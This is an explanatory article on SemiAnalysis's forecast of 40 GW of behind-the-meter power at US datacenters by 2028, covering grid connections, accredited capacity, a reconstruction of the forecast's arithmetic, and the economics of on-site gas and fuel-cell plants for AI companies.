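# SemiAnalysis's forecast of 40 GW of behind-the-meter power at US datacenters by 2028

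## How a datacenter gets its power, and what "behind the meter" means

Behind-the-meter power is electricity that a customer generates on its own side of the meter between it and the public grid. Since 2024, developers of datacenters (the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models) have turned to it on a large scale, mostly by burning natural gas, because a big grid connection can take years. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and datacenters, forecast that behind-the-meter capacity at US datacenters would head towards 40 gigawatts (GW) or more by 2028. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. To judge the forecast, a reader needs to know how the grid serves a large customer and which sense of "behind the meter" is meant, since people in the industry use the term for quite different things.

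### From the power plant to the datacenter

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution lines deliver it to most homes and businesses. A local utility sells it to the final customer. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a guide for the US Congress, describes buying from the utility as the most common arrangement for datacenters and the one most developers still prefer. A datacenter can also sign a contract with a particular power plant, but under the usual contract the plant delivers its output to the grid and the datacenter draws from the grid, so the datacenter still needs a full grid connection. Building a plant behind the meter allows a datacenter to have a smaller grid connection, or none.

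A large grid connection requires both generation and the wires and equipment to deliver the power. Lawson and colleagues explain that the US system has enough of each to take on new customers for most hours of the year. Utilities plan for the few hours when it may not, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. When a datacenter asks for 1,000 MW, the utility checks whether it could meet that demand in those hours while still serving everyone else. If it couldn't, the datacenter waits for new infrastructure. Even a site beside a transmission line may have to wait if the region runs short of generation on a January night, or if no transformer can pass another 1,000 MW to the site. In *US Grid Constraints*, the SemiAnalysis article that contains the 40 GW forecast, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) give the example of a utility that agrees to supply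 500 MW in 2027 but later moves the date to 2029 because it can't get the transformers and circuit breakers sooner.

A utility usually holds a monopoly in its territory. Across much of the country, a grid operator runs the transmission system and the wholesale market for many utilities. PJM does this for all or part of 13 states in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, plus the District of Columbia, and ERCOT does it for most of Texas. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, while states regulate retail sales and local distribution, and decide what power plants may go where. The law firm Pillsbury notes that even very large customers, such as steel mills, have for decades counted as retail customers under state oversight. FERC has no authority over wholesale trade on most of the Texas grid, because that part exchanges no power with neighbouring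 states.

Datacenters strain this division of labour. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or rewrite their rules for connecting large users, including those that bring their own generation.

A private power plant is still regulated. It needs state and local permits, and its ownership can matter to regulators as much as its emissions. In many states, one utility has the exclusive right to sell electricity in an area. The law firm Nelson Mullins warns that an independent company that owns a plant and sells the output to the datacenter next door may therefore violate rules against unauthorized retail service, even if the power never travels over public lines.

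### Four ways to connect

*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a later SemiAnalysis article, sorts datacenters by what the grid connection allows. The table applies this scheme to a datacenter that needs 1,000 MW at full load. The figures in the grid-parallel rows come from the article, and the last two rows assume the same 1,200 MW plant.

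| Connection | Local plant | Most it may import | What the site must supply at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | Backup only | 1,000 MW | Nothing |
| Grid-parallel, small plant | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | Nothing |
| Grid-parallel, large plant, full import | 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | Nothing |
| Grid-parallel, large plant, limited import | 1,200 MW | 250 MW | At least 750 MW |
| Export-only | 1,200 MW | None | 1,000 MW |
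| Off-grid | 1,200 MW | None | 1,000 MW |

Datacenters have traditionally drawn their power from the grid, usually with diesel generators for outages. These generators are on the datacenter's side of the meter, but they run only a few hours a year, and the debate over behind-the-meter power is about the main supply.

In a grid-parallel arrangement, both the grid and the local plant can power the computers. A 1,000 MW datacenter with a 250 MW plant still buys 750 MW from the grid when the plant is running. With a 1,200 MW plant, it can normally supply all its own power. But if it also keeps the right to import 1,000 MW, the utility has to be ready to deliver all of that on the worst day of the year, which is no easier than serving a datacenter with no plant. A lower import limit reduces that obligation. With a 250 MW cap, the grid needs capacity for only 250 MW, and generators or batteries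 on the site must supply the other 750 MW. If the whole plant fails, the operator has to find 750 MW elsewhere behind the meter or shut down that much load. ERCOT has included such caps in its new connection rules.

The same logic applies to power sent from the site to the grid. JD Supra's *FERC’s PJM Co-Location Order* describes an example from a December 2025 FERC order, in which a 1,000 MW generator paired with a 900 MW datacenter can ask for the right to send only the remaining 100 MW to the grid.

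Export-only sites can sell surplus power to the grid but aren't allowed to buy from it. Holbrook and colleagues explain that these sites aren't off-grid, because the datacenter stays electrically connected to the grid through the power plant. It therefore shares the grid's frequency and the steadying effect of all the heavy spinning machinery connected to it.

An off-grid datacenter has no operating connection to the grid. Its power plant may be on the same site or, as the law firm Troutman (2026) notes, on a nearby site connected by private lines. People also call these datacenters "islanded", though engineers use the same word for a grid-connected site that has temporarily opened its breaker and is running on its own generators.

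### The machines

A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and uses the hot exhaust to spin a shaft that drives a generator. Turbines range from trailer-mounted units of about 35 MW, derived from jet engines, to machines of roughly 400 MW, which utilities like to pair with a steam turbine that runs on the waste heat (a "combined cycle" plant). A reciprocating engine is a piston engine; the ones used here burn gas and drive generators of roughly 0.5 to 20 MW. A fuel cell turns gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it, and Bloom Energy has nearly all the datacenter orders for fuel cells.

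The size of each generating unit determines how much power a site loses when one fails. A developer could assemble 1,200 MW from three of the largest turbines or from about 280 engines of 4.25 MW each. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, uses hundreds of engines of that size. If one of the three turbines fails, 800 MW remain, which leaves the off-grid site 200 MW short, though the site with a 250 MW import limit can still run everything. If one of the 280 engines fails, both sites can still run everything.

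### Why the counts disagree

In *Bypassing the Grid*, a running survey by the research firm Cleanview, Thomas lists 59 US datacenters that plan to build their own power behind the meter, totalling about 90 GW. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) compares that figure with the 12 projects and 10.6 GW counted by Occam Edge, a firm that analyses infrastructure risk. Some of the gap may come from how strictly each firm screens out speculative projects. Occam Edge's count is also narrower because it includes only sites where on-site power is the primary supply.

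Changes over time complicate this further, because many of these plants are bridge power, meant to run the datacenter until its grid connection arrives. At Meta's datacenter in El Paso, according to Thomas, 813 small gas generators will run off-grid for the first five years, after which the local utility will probably seek to connect them to its system. Colossus 1, the Memphis datacenter that Elon Musk's company xAI started up on mobile gas generators in 2024, has already switched to the grid. Two other projects, Joule in Utah and Monarch in West Virginia, are planned without a utility connection. The same survey includes all four projects.

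Bridges seem to be the larger group. Argus Media's *Behind-the-meter buildouts hurt grid* (2026) reports that Schneider Electric, an equipment maker, was tracking 40 GW of planned behind-the-meter projects in March 2026. This figure is unrelated to SemiAnalysis's 40 GW. The developers of 80% said they intended to connect to the grid, and those of the other 20% said they would stay off it, so permanent islands made up about 8 GW of the plans.

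These plans can change, though. Schneider's president, Aamir Paul, warned that a temporary plant may well become permanent once it has its permits and the money has been spent. Thomas suspects that Meta's supposedly islanded site in Bowling Green, Ohio, will end up on the grid, partly because satellite images show it within a few hundred feet of a large substation.

Even SemiAnalysis uses these labels inconsistently. In June, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues named Meta's El Paso and Louisiana sites while discussing datacenters expected to stay off-grid for a long time or permanently. Thomas, however, treats El Paso as a five-year bridge. In September, Holbrook and colleagues described Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana as a customer of the utility Entergy, whose new gas plants will serve it over the grid, and said explicitly that it was not a behind-the-meter project.

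A bridge plant that powers a datacenter through 2028 belongs in a 2028 total even if it is an idle backup by 2032. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect most behind-the-meter sites to be bridges, so "40 GW behind the meter" is a very different prediction from "40 GW off-grid for good". Analysts could also reasonably disagree about the site with a 250 MW import limit, which one might count as 1,000 MW of behind-the-meter datacenter and another as 750 MW.

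### Nameplate, accredited and IT capacity

A third analyst could count that site as 1,200 MW, its nameplate capacity, which is the maximum output of its generators whether or not they are available when needed. Announcements and equipment orders normally use nameplate figures, which overstate the power a customer can rely on. For example, the cloud company Nebius ordered 328 MW of Bloom fuel cells with a guaranteed output of only about 250 MW.

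Grid operators make a similar deduction. A plant's accredited capacity is the part of its nameplate capacity that the operator counts on when need is greatest. Operators usually calculate it with a method called effective load carrying capability, or ELCC. Roughly, planners simulate the grid through many hours of weather and breakdowns, then compare how much expected shortages fall with an extra megawatt of a given type and with a megawatt that never fails. The result depends on the rest of the grid as well as the plant. For example, solar panels all produce at about the same hours, so each new one helps less than the last.

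The deductions are large. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* gives nuclear plants 96%, combined-cycle gas plants 75%, four-hour batteries 57% and solar panels that track the sun 7%. A gas turbine gets 59% without a backup fuel and 76% with one, which suggests that a good part of the deduction without one reflects the risk that gas won't arrive. Ratings also change from year to year. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* gave the gas turbine without a backup fuel 67%.

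IT capacity is the power available to the computing equipment, after cooling and other overheads. It is the figure AI companies care about, and it can be much smaller than the capacity of the power plant. Project Jupiter, a campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI in New Mexico, is planned to have 2.45 GW of fuel cells and 1.3 GW of IT capacity, which is about 53% of the fuel cells' capacity.

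Suppose the 1,200 MW plant in the running example consists of plain gas turbines in PJM's territory and offers all its capacity to the grid. A headline could then use any of three figures: the plant's nameplate capacity of 1,200 MW, its accredited capacity of 708 MW (59% of nameplate), or the campus's IT capacity, which is about 640 MW if the campus resembles Jupiter. A year earlier, the same plant's accredited capacity would have been 804 MW.

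### Reserve margin and headroom

Grid operators keep more capacity than they expect to need, because plants break down and forecasts can be wrong. The reserve margin is that excess as a percentage of forecast peak demand. PJM aims for about 20%, measured in installed capacity, which is close to nameplate capacity. It sets the target so that shortages should occur no more than about once in ten years.

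Grid headroom is the accredited supply left for new customers after subtracting peak demand and required reserves. In PJM, it is currently negative. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite PJM's auction for the year from June 2027, which secured a reserve margin of 14.4% and fell about 6,500 MW of accredited capacity short of its requirement. The next auction fell about 6,800 MW short, according to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. Even with negative headroom, PJM would still have more capacity than its forecast peak demand, but its reserves would be smaller than its own standard requires. Each new datacenter on the grid reduces those reserves further.

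A datacenter doesn't necessarily fix this by bringing its own power plant. If the example datacenter joined PJM as an ordinary customer and connected its 1,200 MW of turbines to the grid, it would add 1,000 MW of peak demand and 708 MW of accredited supply. Ignoring reserves, headroom would fall by nearly 300 MW, even though the turbines' rated capacity exceeds the datacenter's demand by 200 MW. If the datacenter and its turbines stayed off-grid, they would use no headroom, and only the datacenter would bear the risk of a breakdown.

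## What SemiAnalysis forecast and how it reached the number

SemiAnalysis argues that the US grid is about to run out of headroom while datacenter construction keeps accelerating, so most large new datacenters will have to bring their own supply. In the article of June 25, 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put figures on each part of this argument:

- US datacenter additions rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030.
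- The grid gains barely 15 GW a year of net new accredited capacity, rising to 20 GW or more by the end of the decade.
- Headroom, already close to zero, turns negative by 2027.
- Behind-the-meter power supplies well over half of new US datacenters from 2028.
- The market for behind-the-meter datacenter equipment passes 50 GW a year by 2029.

*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article from a week earlier, gives Texas's record peak demand as about 85 GW. By these numbers, new datacenters alone would be adding almost that much demand in a single year by 2030.

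The list omits the 40 GW figure because, in the free part of the article, it appears only in the title, "Towards 40GW+ of Behind-The-Meter Datacenter by 2028?", which is phrased as a question. A reader has to infer what it measures from the other figures, so it helps to know where those come from.

### Demand, headroom and supply

SemiAnalysis separately estimates datacenter demand, existing headroom and new grid supply, then subtracts the last two from demand. The remainder is the demand left for behind-the-meter power to meet because the grid can't.

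SemiAnalysis starts its demand estimate with its *Datacenter Industry Model*, which covers more than 5,000 facilities and forecasts the IT capacity of each site. It draws on property records, power usage, public-records requests and satellite images. SemiAnalysis checks the total against a forecast of AI chip shipments and a model of what AI companies earn from their computing.

Much of the forecasting work is deciding which announcements to believe. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that a project usually leaves the riskiest stage once it has at least two of three things: land, a defined source of power, and permits. By their count, 311 GW of the more than 410 GW of large connection requests in Texas is "phantom" demand. They cite Data City, a planned 5 GW campus whose developer promised 300 MW in 2026. Satellite images showed no construction, so a forecaster who believed the announcement would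 now be reporting a delay to a project that had never been under way.

This method should work best for the near future, because a building due in 2026 is already visible from above. In the six months to June, the firm's forecast of the capacity that hyperscalers would have in their own North American buildings at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for leased buildings by less than 5%. The forecast is therefore stable, but it could still be wrong. SynMax, a competing data firm, expects only 14 to 16 GW of US additions in 2026 (*2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16*).

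Knuhtsen and colleagues explain that early-stage projects enter their model in 2028 or later, and that more of these projects exist than developers can build. The 2028 estimate must therefore depend less on visible construction than the estimates for earlier years, and more on judgments about which projects will be built and how many chips AI companies will want.

SemiAnalysis calculates headroom region by region, using each grid operator's rules for accredited capacity and reserves. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues admit that utilities often don't know how much headroom they have, and that skilled developers can find some that the standard calculation misses. In September, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that the US grid would run out of headroom in 2028, a year later than the date in the June article. They gave no reason for the change in the free part of their article.

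The supply estimate covers about 40,000 generating assets. The sales page for SemiAnalysis' *Energy Model*, the paid product behind the forecast, lists "25,000+" generating units, and it isn't clear whether the two counts measure the same thing. The analysts estimate the quarter when each planned plant will start up, again using construction records and satellite images. They expect less than 10 GW of new gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, because too few plants are far enough along, and more from 2028.

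Solar and batteries each add more than 20 GW of nameplate capacity a year in this forecast, but SemiAnalysis gives them little accredited value. A four-hour battery helps with shortages of up to four hours. Once a region has enough of these batteries, the remaining dangerous shortages are longer, and adding another four-hour battery does little to help. Eight-hour batteries would start with a high rating and then lose it in the same way. After these deductions, everything under construction comes to about 15 GW a year.

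### Working through the subtraction

SemiAnalysis describes the additions as "+21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030". These are almost certainly annual amounts, although SemiAnalysis doesn't say so outright. If they were running totals, the US would add only 63 GW over four years, or about 16 GW a year, and 15 to 20 GW of new supply would nearly cover that, leaving little shortage. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros, the lead author, described additions of tens of gigawatts a year on a Latitude Media podcast recorded as the article was coming out. He said they would grow by roughly 50% annually, which would bring them to about 100 GW a year by 2030. SynMax also reads the 21 GW as capacity coming online during 2026.

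The free text gives only the first and last years, so the table fills in the years between by assuming steady growth from 21 to 84 GW over four years, or about 41% a year. The interpolation and the subtraction are illustrative, not SemiAnalysis's own figures. The table also assumes that the grid adds 15 to 20 GW of accredited capacity every year and that datacenters get all of it. It excludes reserves and any headroom from earlier years.

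| Year | Datacenter additions | Left after 15–20 GW of new grid supply | Share of additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 21 GW | 1–6 GW | 5–29% |
| 2027 | 30 GW | 10–15 GW | 33–50% |
| 2028 | 42 GW | 22–27 GW | 52–64% |
| 2029 | 59 GW | 39–44 GW | 66–75% |
| 2030 | 84 GW | 64–69 GW | 76–82% |

The rough version reproduces SemiAnalysis's main claims fairly well. In 2026 the shortfall is small enough for leftover headroom to absorb most of it, using up that headroom. In 2028 the share passes one half. Factories, chip plants and other customers will also need some of the new supply, which pushes the share higher, towards "well over half".

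But the gap is the difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either one changes it a lot. If datacenter additions in 2028 turn out 20% lower than forecast, at about 34 GW, the gap shrinks by roughly a third, to between 14 and 19 GW.

The forecast is just as sensitive to assumptions about supply. Shayle Kann, the investor who hosts the Latitude Media podcast, told Eliahou Ontiveros that he expected far more generation, around 35 GW a year after accreditation, though he said his numbers were off the top of his head. If he is right, and datacenters get all of it, the 2028 remainder shrinks to 7 GW, or 17% of additions, and behind-the-meter power doesn't reach half of additions until 2030. Eliahou Ontiveros disagreed about the accredited value of solar and batteries, and replied that even Kann's total was small next to what datacenters would need. That is true for 2030 but much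 less so for 2028.

Behind-the-meter plants won't necessarily serve all the demand that the grid can't. Some of it could go unmet, with datacenters opening late or never. Some could fit on the grid if datacenters agreed to cut their consumption for a limited number of hours a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues accept that this load flexibility could easily free up tens of gigawatts, which is as large as the whole 2028 gap. They set it aside because they expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow adoption, and they promise a separate article on it. They also leave transmission for later. Including it could widen the gap, since a region with spare generation may still lack the lines to deliver it.

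SemiAnalysis has since become more bullish about demand. In October, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecast 50 GW of additions in 2027, up from an earlier 43 GW. These figures seem to be global, so they can't replace the 30 GW in the table.

### What the 40 GW probably measures

The most consistent reading of the 40 GW in the title is all datacenter load powered behind the meter by the end of 2028. The figure could instead cover only what starts up during that year, and it could measure the datacenters' IT capacity or the nameplate capacity of their power plants rather than their total load.

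Holbrook and colleagues expect about 3 GW of US IT capacity to run on behind-the-meter power by the end of 2026. In SemiAnalysis's earlier article on on-site gas, *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) say that Texas sites typically plan for a peak load, including cooling, of 1.4 to 1.5 times IT capacity. At 1.4 times, 3 GW of IT capacity is about 4 GW of load. Adding the remainders for 2027 and 2028 from the table gives a total of 36 to 46 GW by the end of 2028, which the title's "Towards 40GW+" describes reasonably well. The title's unit is also gigawatts of "datacenter", which fits load better than generator capacity.

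The forecast could mean 40 GW added in 2028 alone only if SemiAnalysis's figures of 21 and 84 GW are IT capacity. They may be, because its datacenter model measures IT capacity, although the June article calls its demand estimate "gross power demand". The 42 GW of IT capacity added in 2028 would then need about 59 GW at peak, leaving 39 to 44 GW for behind-the-meter plants that year. If the additions in the table are instead total load, behind-the-meter plants would supply 40 of the year's 42 GW, and the grid's new supply would have almost no datacenters to serve.

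On this reading, behind-the-meter plants would be serving 65 to 75 GW of load by the end of 2028. SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of firm equipment orders in September, so practically all of that equipment, and probably more, would have to be running a little over two years later. Holbrook and colleagues call the path from order to finished plant long and challenging. It is more believable that the 40 GW is a running total, though SemiAnalysis has not confirmed this.

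On that reading, 40 GW of load corresponds to about 29 GW of IT capacity. The generators' nameplate capacity would be higher than 40 GW, because an isolated plant needs spares. Pandey and colleagues estimate that spares add 10 to 17% at OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, which has 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT capacity. Adding the same percentage to 40 GW of load gives 44 to 47 GW of generators. If the 40 GW in the title instead refers to generators, the Shackelford ratio of engines to IT capacity implies about 24 GW of IT capacity.

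In September, Holbrook and colleagues also predicted several years of "triple-digit growth" from the 3 GW base, which could leave the total well below 40 GW at the end of 2028. Triple-digit growth means at least doubling each year, and two doublings would take 3 GW of IT capacity to 12 GW by then, or about 17 GW of load. Reaching the 40 GW of load in the June title would require behind-the-meter capacity to more than triple in both 2027 and 2028, which would also count as triple-digit growth.

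The equipment forecast is less useful because its "total addressable market" of 50 GW a year refers to potential sales. A company may buy a generator well before running it, or buy one for a project that fails. Still, the 50 GW figure is in line with the rest of the forecast, since the 39 to 44 GW remainder for 2029 would require 43 to 52 GW of generators with an allowance for spares.

It is harder to tell which sites SemiAnalysis would include. The June article lists about 2.9 GW of planned Texas datacenter load beside existing power plants, including 1,200 MW for Amazon next to the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. These datacenters are literally behind the meter, but the plants were already supplying the grid, so taking over their output doesn't close a national gap in supply. (Texas limits the loss to the grid. Holbrook and colleagues report that under the two such arrangements approved by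 May 2026, the plants must return their full output to the grid within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT.) SemiAnalysis also includes sites with a capped grid connection, but doesn't say in the free text whether it counts all or only part of their load.

### Who SemiAnalysis is and what outsiders can check

Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis and co-wrote the June article. The firm had about 90 staff in mid-2026, according to an interview with him that Zhang Yaqi summarised for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It is best known for its newsletter on chips and AI infrastructure, which it says has more than 284,000 monthly readers. It also sells institutions fourteen detailed models on subjects ranging from memory chips to the cost of datacenters in orbit. Its customers for these include hyperscalers, semiconductor companies and investors.

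SemiAnalysis markets its Energy Model to utilities, datacenter developers, equipment manufacturers and investors. Some of these customers benefit when people believe grid power is scarce, most obviously generator makers and their shareholders. Others, such as a hyperscaler deciding where to build, lose money if the forecast is too high or too low. SemiAnalysis has also published views that its audience might not welcome. In the June article, it repeated a warning that gas turbine orders could be near a temporary peak, which is bad news for the largest turbine makers.

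The firm has another tie to the companies it covers. Long Yue, also writing for Wallstreetcn, reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, OpenAI and others had donated more than $50 million of hardware for a SemiAnalysis benchmark. The benchmark measures chips and has no direct connection to the power forecast.

SemiAnalysis sells the Energy Model separately from its newsletter, as an Excel workbook with quarterly updates and calls with the analysts. Anyone can read the headline figures and the general method for free, and can compare individual inputs with public records such as PJM's auction results or a state's air permits. But the free text leaves out the headroom in each region, the accredited value given to each type of plant, and the full list of behind-the-meter projects, so an outsider can't rerun the calculation or test how a different assumption would change the 40 GW.

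The best free comparison comes from Cleanview, which tracks behind-the-meter projects through permits and company filings. It forecasts 13 GW of cumulative capacity by the end of 2027 if every project with a signed tenant arrives on time, and as little as 5 GW if many run late. Reaching 40 GW by the end of 2028 would then require adding 27 to 35 GW that year. The low end, 27 GW, matches the top of the range for the 2028 remainder in the table. The two forecasts are therefore compatible only if nearly every project with a signed tenant arrives on time through 2027 and the grid's new supply stays near 15 GW.

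### How the December 2025 article has held up

Pandey and colleagues published their article on December 30, 2025, when nearly every large AI cluster outside Elon Musk's still ran on grid power. They predicted that on-site gas generation would at least double each year, and that a wide range of manufacturers would benefit, not just the familiar turbine makers. They counted 12 suppliers that each had more than 400 MW of US datacenter orders.

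That forecast was right about the direction. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues had counted 22 suppliers with orders of several hundred megawatts, a slightly looser threshold. Google, long the most reluctant hyperscaler, had chosen 930 MW of off-grid turbines for a campus in Armstrong County, Texas. Most of these counts come from SemiAnalysis itself, but the named projects are public.

If anything, the December article was too cautious about how quickly factories would respond. It described most manufacturers as wary of expanding after earlier booms ended badly, and reported that Caterpillar planned to double its engine production between 2024 and 2030. By September, Caterpillar was aiming to nearly triple its 2024 output of large engines. The engine maker INNIO expected to grow from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030.

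The December article's warnings have held up too. Pandey and colleagues wrote that an air permit could take a year or more even in states that issue them quickly, and that permits were already delaying one of Oracle's gigawatt-scale sites. In April 2026 the developer of Project Jupiter, the Oracle campus in New Mexico, withdrew its applications for gas turbines and switched to fuel cells.

This record supports SemiAnalysis's ability to spot trends, but there is less evidence that it can predict their size and timing, as its forecast of 40 GW by 2028 tries to do. In March 2024, SemiAnalysis forecast that US power demand from AI would grow from about 3 GW in 2023 to more than 28 GW by 2026. The December article called that forecast "very accurate", although 2026 had not yet begun.

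Timing is difficult to forecast even for a single project that the firm follows closely. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their date for first power at Project Jupiter to 2029 because the gas pipeline had run into trouble with state and federal regulators. In September, Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2.45 GW of fuel cells by mid-2028, if the project cleared several more hurdles. Jupiter would add 1.3 GW of IT capacity to a 2028 total under the September schedule and nothing under the June one. That 1.3 GW is more than 40% of the capacity SemiAnalysis expected to be running behind the meter at the end of 2026.

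## Why AI companies would pay for their own power plants

On-site power usually costs more than grid power, so a shortage of grid power leads to private power plants only if AI companies are willing to pay for them. SemiAnalysis argues that the extra cost is tiny compared with the cost of waiting for grid power.

### Speed and control over the date

Developers mostly want their on-site plants running in 2027 or 2028, while grid dates often slip towards 2030, according to Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. The uncertainty about grid dates is as damaging as the wait. Eliahou Ontiveros said every US developer has a story about a utility going back on a promised date. He told Latitude Media that a gigawatt of AI datacenter takes about $50 billion of capital. If the chips arrive before the power, their owner has paid for machines that earn nothing while newer ones come onto the market.

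In the earlier example, a utility delays 500 MW of supply from 2027 to 2029. After cooling and other overheads, that would power about 360 MW of IT capacity. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a company renting out AI computing takes in $10 to 12 billion per GW a year, so the two-year delay would cost it $7 to 9 billion in revenue. The actual loss is smaller if the company can use its chips elsewhere or hasn't bought them yet.

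A utility that delivers power late often pays no penalty, even when the customer has committed billions of dollars. Holbrook and colleagues attribute this to the contracts, which bind a utility less tightly than a contract with an on-site power supplier. A utility depends on transformer factories and permits it doesn't control, and if it did owe a penalty, regulators would have to decide whether its shareholders or its other customers paid. A datacenter also can't switch to a more punctual utility without moving.

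An on-site power supplier can guarantee a delivery date, a capacity and a level of uptime. Bajarin (2026), in *The Behind-the-Meter AI Buildout*, argues that these guarantees shift the risk of delay from the AI company to the supplier, and that the datacenter can still add a grid connection later. He concludes that on-site power can be the better choice even when it costs more.

But no supplier of a $5 billion power plant can insure the buyer against tens of billions of dollars in lost AI revenue. The buyer also can't fully control when the power arrives, because an on-site plant needs permits, gas, transformers and switchgear too. A company that signs separate contracts for its building and its power may have to pay for one while it waits for the other.

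### What a gigawatt earns

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid power plant costs about $5 billion per GW of IT capacity, and that selling the use of AI models brings in up to $100 billion per GW a year. At the maximum, a datacenter's revenue would equal the cost of its power plant in about 18 days.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, explain how they reach the $100 billion. They simulate a leading AI model running on Nvidia's GB300 chips, with a workload recorded from real coding sessions. They then multiply the model's output by API prices, which are what AI companies charge software developers to use a model in their own programs. The figure is therefore an estimate of what an extra gigawatt could earn if customers used all of it and paid full price. It applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, and to Microsoft, which can sell OpenAI's models itself.

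The $10 to 12 billion figure applies to a cloud company that owns chips and rents them out. The same analysts estimate that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, can charge $30 to 50 billion per GW a year because it delivers large clusters within three to five months. That premium is good evidence that customers will pay more to get computing sooner.

Whole-company revenue is a useful check on the $5 billion. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, reported that OpenAI had about 1.9 GW of computing and more than $20 billion of annualized revenue in 2025, or more than $10 billion per GW. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats such OpenAI capacity figures as IT power, so the result is comparable with the $5 billion. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* does the same calculation with revenue from April 2026. Its results are probably too high, because it divides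 by 2025 capacity, and its capacity figure for Anthropic is an estimate by OpenAI, a competitor.

| Seller | Revenue per GW a year | Days to take in $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI company selling everything through its API (simulated) | $100 billion | 18 |
| SpaceX renting out computing at short notice | $30–50 billion | 37–61 |
| Anthropic as a whole, April 2026 | $21 billion | 85 |
| OpenAI as a whole, April 2026 | $13 billion | 145 |
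| OpenAI as a whole, 2025 | $10.5 billion | 174 |
| Cloud company renting out chips | $10–12 billion | 152–183 |

The companies earn far less than the simulated figure partly because they use much of their computing to train new models and serve free users, which brings in no API revenue. The capacity SemiAnalysis expects to be built also can't all earn $100 billion a year per gigawatt of IT capacity. If the forecast 40 GW of load contains about 29 GW of IT capacity, total revenue would have to reach $2.9 trillion a year, and prices would presumably fall long before then.

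None of these figures is profit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes about $35 billion of debt for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips for Anthropic, and $15.2 billion of loans for 1.43 GW of buildings. If chips cost $35 billion per GW and last five years, they cost a cloud company $7 billion of its $10 to 12 billion each year. The remaining $3 to 5 billion would cover the power plant in 12 to 20 months, but it also has to pay for the building, fuel, staff and interest.

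An AI company that rents its chips for $12 billion and sells their output for $100 billion has $88 billion left, so the plant still costs it only about three weeks of income. It may spend that income on training. Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt* quotes an interview in which Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described Anthropic as able to do this, with revenue as high as $50 million per MW. The case for on-site power is therefore decent for a company that rents out chips and much stronger for one with customers waiting to buy its models.

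### The price of the electricity

Pandey and colleagues find that on-site power is usually more expensive than grid power, sometimes much more, mainly because each site needs its own spare generators. For a rough estimate of how much this matters, assume that a campus with 1 GW of IT capacity draws 1.4 GW around the clock from a $5 billion plant. Assume also that the owner pays 8% interest on a loan it repays steadily, and that gas costs $4 per million BTU (British thermal units, a measure of heat). A fuel cell uses 6,000 to 7,000 BTU of gas per kilowatt-hour.

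If the plant runs for ten years, its power costs $81 to 85 per MWh before maintenance. If it is used for only five years as a bridge to grid power and has no value afterwards, the cost rises to $122 to 126. Simple gas turbines need more fuel, which could add $12 to 22. Compared with an assumed grid price of $80 per MWh, power from the ten-year plant costs $1 to 5 more, and power from the five-year plant costs $42 to 46 more.

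That premium is about $550 million a year for the whole campus, or roughly 5% of what a cloud company would earn from renting out the chips and half a percent of the simulated API revenue. Grid power also has costs that aren't included in the price per MWh. Holbrook and colleagues argue that cheap gigawatt-scale connections no longer exist, because a new customer of that size now needs new generation built for it wherever it connects.

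### Accepting more downtime

Engineers describe reliability in "nines". Two nines (99% uptime) allows about 88 hours of downtime a year, three nines (99.9%) about 9 hours, and four nines (99.99%) about 53 minutes. According to Pandey and colleagues, the average US grid supply achieved 99.93% over ten years, or about six hours of outages a year. Datacenters traditionally added batteries and backup generators to reach five nines (99.999%), or about five minutes of downtime a year.

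Matching that with an isolated plant would take so many spare machines that few companies would pay for it. But AI companies now accept less reliable power. Large training clusters break down often enough that a perfect power supply would be partly wasted, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that companies now tolerate more interruptions when serving customers too. Many of Meta's newest AI datacenters aim for only two nines (99%) of reliability and have no backup generators. Meta can do this more easily than Amazon or Google because it mostly runs its own services and has no cloud customers.

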